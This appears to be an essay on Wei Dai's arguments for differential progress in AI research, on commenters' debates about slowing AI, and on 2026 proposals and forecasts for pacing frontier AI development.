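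These numbers only matter if value keeps growing as the future gets larger and better. Many people would say that a peaceful, free and prosperous civilisation already has most of what is worth having, and that it is not very important whether it fills one galaxy or a billion. On that view, a society that survived could reach 90 per cent of the possible value without anyone steering it there, so making survival certain would matter more than improving what follows. Dai's worry about mediocre futures would then be less serious, although a Malthusian world would still be bad on almost any view.

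People with different values might also reach a good outcome by bargaining. Someone who wants to fill distant galaxies with happy minds and someone who wants to preserve the Earth can both get nearly everything they want. *Better Futures* takes this possibility seriously but doesn't treat it as a safe default, partly because people can also use threats to get their way. People also need something to offer in a bargain, and Dai expected cautious people to lose this if they had to keep waiting while their competitors went ahead.

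## What the argument implies for strategy

If it matters which problems researchers solve first, the natural policy is to speed up some research and hold back the rest. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), called this differential intellectual progress and defined it as putting progress that reduces risk ahead of progress that increases it. For AI, this means solving safety problems faster than capability problems, so that the first superhuman AI is safe. They were extending Bostrom's 2002 proposal of differential technological development, which meant holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers.

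The definition leaves open which research increases risk. Improving speech recognition doesn't seem to increase it the way engineering a more contagious virus clearly does, but Dai's timing argument gives a reason to count it. If it counts, so does most of a scientific field, which makes the policy much harder to carry out.

### Smarter people before smarter machines

Dai's own plan went beyond reordering AI research. In his 2011 post on strategy, he assumed that humanity would eventually want a Friendly superintelligence, because otherwise an unfriendly one would probably appear or civilisation would collapse. People could try to build it from scratch or make themselves more intelligent first. Dai preferred the second option, because humans seemed to him barely intelligent enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, and he thought it would be surprising if they were also intelligent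 enough to build a Friendly one.

Wei Dai suggested raising more geniuses through cloning or embryo selection, improving existing brains with drugs or surgery, or emulating brains and then enhancing the emulations. Meanwhile, people would try to delay all significant AI projects. He estimated the cost of the cloning plan in *Modest Superintelligences*.

Yudkowsky had argued for the opposite order, with work on Friendly AI coming before human enhancement. He argued that AI might be easier than enhancement, just as it might be easier to build a 747 than to inflate a bird to the same size, and in that case waiting for enhanced humans could be fatal. If AI were much harder than enhancement, working on Friendly AI would have done no harm. A reply under Dai's post disputed that it would do no harm. If unfriendly AI is about as hard as enhancement and Friendly AI is much harder, then working on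 Friendly AI takes resources away from enhancement and makes it more likely that unfriendly AI comes first.

The enhancement plan needed a very long delay in AI development. A child born through such a programme in 2012 would still have been at school in 2026, when the leading AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. Another commenter pointed out that highly intelligent people might choose to speed up AI, so getting them to reduce the danger is an alignment problem too.

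Commenters also discussed whether safety research could do harm. One commenter proposed that people interested in Friendly AI avoid dual-use research, meaning work that helps build both Friendly and unfriendly AI. Metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean) and metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress) seemed to the commenter to help only with Friendly AI. Logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted) seemed dual-use, and decision theory did too, to a lesser extent. Researchers could work on dual-use topics privately, but the commenter doubted they could keep secrets well enough.

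Nesov disagreed with Dai about this. He accepted that Friendly AI research might raise the danger over any given number of years, but thought it also improved the odds of eventual success. He put the chance of ever building a Friendly AI at about 3 per cent if nobody worked on it before brain emulation arrived, and about 5 per cent if people did.

Dai asked why Nesov considered only the direct route when open research would also make it less likely that emulation or enhancement came first. Nesov agreed that if a later attempt by emulated or enhanced researchers had a good chance of success, it would be worth sacrificing the present attempt to protect it, but he didn't think it had one. They therefore disagreed mainly about how much better the later researchers would do, which neither could measure. Someone else objected that long-term effects are too hard to predict to justify accepting a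 fairly predictable short-term danger.

### What a convinced researcher could do

The discussion under *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* began with a commenter asking what a typical AI researcher should do after accepting the argument. The commenter thought it absurd to expect this person to leave the field and work on the foundations of value. The researcher might switch to another topic within AI, but it is hard to tell in advance which topics will advance capabilities. The field also rewards impressive demonstrations, so researchers who avoid them get less prestigious jobs, where they have less influence over the next generation's best students.

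Dai replied with five ideas:

- persuade more AI researchers to lend their credibility to the argument and to support projects aimed at a good Singularity;
- convince the most promising researchers, especially young ones, to choose other careers;
- hire the most promising researchers to work in secret;
- take the argument to funding agencies and policymakers;
- publicise it widely enough that promising people don't enter the field.

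Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference, thought the group lacked the "street cred" to persuade anyone. He said it looked like a modern doomsday cult to a typical person, and that publishing recognised AI work would be a good way to start building credibility. Dai agreed that this would help but saw a serious drawback, because such work directly promotes AI progress. Some mainstream researchers already took the Institute seriously, so he preferred to bring them better arguments and ask them to vouch for the cause.

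Another commenter thought that asking people to give up AI would have about zero effect, especially if the message was that everyone else should stop and let the Institute develop it, which would look hypocritical. The commenter suggested splitting the organisation, at least in appearance, into activists and developers. The charge of hypocrisy applied better to Yudkowsky's plan than to Dai's, since Dai doubted that the Institute should be trying to build a Friendly AI.

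The proposal for secret research drew the most criticism. One person thought secret progress was the worst kind, because nobody would catch mistakes and most people would be unprepared for the result. Another saw no reason to believe a few people in a basement could succeed, since Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, used more than 100 algorithms and had a large company behind it. Someone replied that Watson had started with two or three people, and that IBM put in serious resources only after seeing its potential.

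Dai said he hadn't meant to endorse a secret basement project to build AI. He was thinking of hiring exceptional researchers who accepted the argument but couldn't bear to abandon their life's work, so that their results would stay out of the public domain. This plan is more modest, but it still depends on secrecy, which the commenter on dual-use research had thought unlikely to work.

Nobody objected to approaching policymakers. One commenter guessed that the American and Chinese governments had the strongest interest in slowing machine intelligence, and recalled that the US National Security Agency had slightly delayed commercial cryptography by having it classed as a weapon.

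The person who asked the original question found the five ideas interesting but said they missed the point, because a researcher who comes to believe their work does harm needs a "line of retreat", a way to act on the belief using their existing skills and without ending their career. Dai admitted he had completely misread the question, and called it a hard problem that was certainly worth thinking about.

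Researchers now have such a retreat, because they can do safety research, often without changing employer. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) noted that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety and alignment. The questioner had expected that only a gradual change in what the field considers important would avert the danger, and part of that change has happened.

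### Where AI progress begins

A commenter asked Dai what counts as AI progress, and whether he included statistics and machine learning, theoretical work, self-driving cars or speech recognition. The commenter wanted a Schelling point, a boundary that stands out so clearly that people settle on it without negotiating. Dai conceded that there didn't seem to be one. The argument even extends to computer hardware, which people wouldn't ordinarily call AI. Anyone he criticised could ask why he was picking on them when other fields were just as dangerous, and he was "not sure what to do about this". He didn't answer when a commenter pressed him to choose an arbitrary line and defend it.

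Someone else compared avoiding AI progress to holding back a sneeze because the sneeze might, through the butterfly effect, kill people months later. Not sneezing is just as likely to kill someone. The comparison works for research with unforeseeable effects, but not for a method that plainly makes AI systems more capable, because the direction of that effect is predictable even if its size isn't.

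Without a boundary, a single researcher can still ask how much a project is likely to advance capabilities and how much it is likely to advance safety. But a legislature that wrote this question into a law couldn't expect people to know whether they had broken it.

Dai had applied the argument to himself. When someone asked whether he would risk anything, he said he had turned down offers to co-author academic papers on his own updateless decision theory. He had also argued against publishing such papers, although he would have liked to see his name in print as much as anybody. He expected only to slow AI progress somewhat, not to stop it.

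The language models that followed did not obviously draw on updateless decision theory, so the sacrifice probably delayed AI very little. A commenter on Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) complained about this kind of caution, arguing that fear of advancing capabilities had kept people from concrete work on alignment, and that the missed ideas almost certainly outweighed the delay gained. Another commenter thought that advancing capabilities had done more harm than missing opportunities, but admitted that this would be difficult to study without bias.

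### When safety work shortens the time

The 2012 post exempts research that contributes to the solution. By November 2025, Dai thought that much safety research doesn't deserve the exemption. The idea came to him as he tried to work out why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field.

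*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI's release until the problem is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may allow the release anyway. Solving a legible problem removes an obstacle to release and leaves less time for the illegible ones, so Dai concluded that such work has low or even negative expected value. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

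Suppose, with invented dates, that companies will be able to build a superintelligence in 2030, and that researchers will solve the legible problems in 2034 and the illegible ones in 2037. If leaders wait only until the legible problems are solved, they release the system in 2034, three years too early. If extra safety research solves the legible problems by 2031, they release it in 2031, six years too early. But if leaders don't wait for anything, they release it in 2030 either way, so the extra research doesn't bring the release forward.

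Dai's critics attacked the assumption that leaders would delay deployment until legible problems were solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought competition would lead companies to release a system even if someone had clearly shown them a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that one could replace "legible" with "actually likely to hold up deployment" and reach the same conclusion. The argument would still be valid, but its conclusion might apply to very few problems.

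One critic distrusted any argument for avoiding plainly good work because other people might respond badly, and said the standard answer was "good things are good". Dai replied that capabilities researchers could say the same, since a more capable AI also does harm only if someone releases it too early or fails to secure it, and everyone would like a safe and capable AI eventually.

The most serious criticism concerned Carlsmith's case. The critic argued that Anthropic was very unlikely to delay a model just because the document describing how it should behave was below standard, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. The critic also argued that problems are easiest to solve once they are legible, because researchers can then reproduce them in experiments. Dai's comparison assumed that the two kinds of work were equally tractable, which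 will often be false.

Dai also recorded an objection he attributed to Christiano, that some obscure problems have better-understood ones as prerequisites. For example, researchers may have to learn to align today's models before they can align models too capable for people to supervise. Dai asked in response whether there were even more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

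When readers asked for examples, Dai said that AI helping terrorists build biological weapons is a legible problem for most AI companies. He was reluctant to name illegible problems because he expected most readers to dismiss them, but he later published a list. It includes the need for AI to be competent at philosophy and the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good. These problems are much closer to the values problem than any that currently delays a release.

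### Slowing down in 2026

In 2012 Dai hoped for a small slowdown and had almost nobody to help bring it about. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI research. The signatories include credible researchers of the kind Dai had wanted to recruit, such as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

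The letter's signatories ask for the option to slow down, but not for a slowdown yet. They explain that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. One hope in the 2011 thread was that more intelligent people would see the danger more clearly and so be less tempted to cut corners. The signatories are evidence against this, because they see the danger clearly and their companies are still racing.

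In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His reasoning resembles Dai's, but he worries about a wider range of harms, including cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation that includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Amodei still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely.

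Anthropic also took two steps on its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

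Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, put the effect of the six weeks on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and thought the project's model slightly underestimated the effect. Six weeks is a long time in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but the effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. With the dates invented earlier to illustrate the timing argument, an effect of 2 to 3 days would improve the odds by two or three in ten thousand.

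The waiting periods would do more. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much the periods would delay superintelligence, while Lifland looked at two earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
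|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | – |

The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. The estimates come from the same group's modelling, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. Even so, the estimated delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the danger.

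The delay also gives Anthropic six more weeks to secure and align that particular model, even if the rest of the industry hardly slows down. Counting days misses this benefit. The delay is some evidence that leaders do wait to solve problems they understand. But if they do, Dai's 2025 argument applies, and anyone who helps Anthropic solve those problems sooner may also shorten the wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. Häggström, who wants to stop the car, thought after reading the new essay that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

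The old charge of hypocrisy fits Anthropic better than it fitted Dai. Amodei hopes that competitors will follow Anthropic's example and copy its safety practices, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Anthropic's example also encourages other companies to race to superintelligence, and he considers the safety practices woefully inadequate anyway.

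Lifland thinks making the danger very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and try hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

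Governments that reached such an agreement would still have to decide what to slow down, a question Dai couldn't answer in 2012. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to automate AI research or chip design. An international project would have a monopoly on training runs both very large and aimed at such capabilities. Companies outside the project could still build AI for cancer screening. Governments would use grants and prizes to encourage AI that helps with forecasting, negotiation and ethical deliberation.

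This is a more practical boundary than "AI progress". Very few companies can afford training runs of that size, so inspectors could watch them closely. Forethought adds that financial fraud is illegal even though no law can list every form it takes. But a reader asked what would count as AI that can meaningfully do AI research, and this is getting harder to answer because today's leading models are general. The system that a company sells for forecasting may also be good at writing the code for its successor. Forethought acknowledges that someone could also retrain a permitted model to do prohibited work, and that this may be too difficult to prevent.
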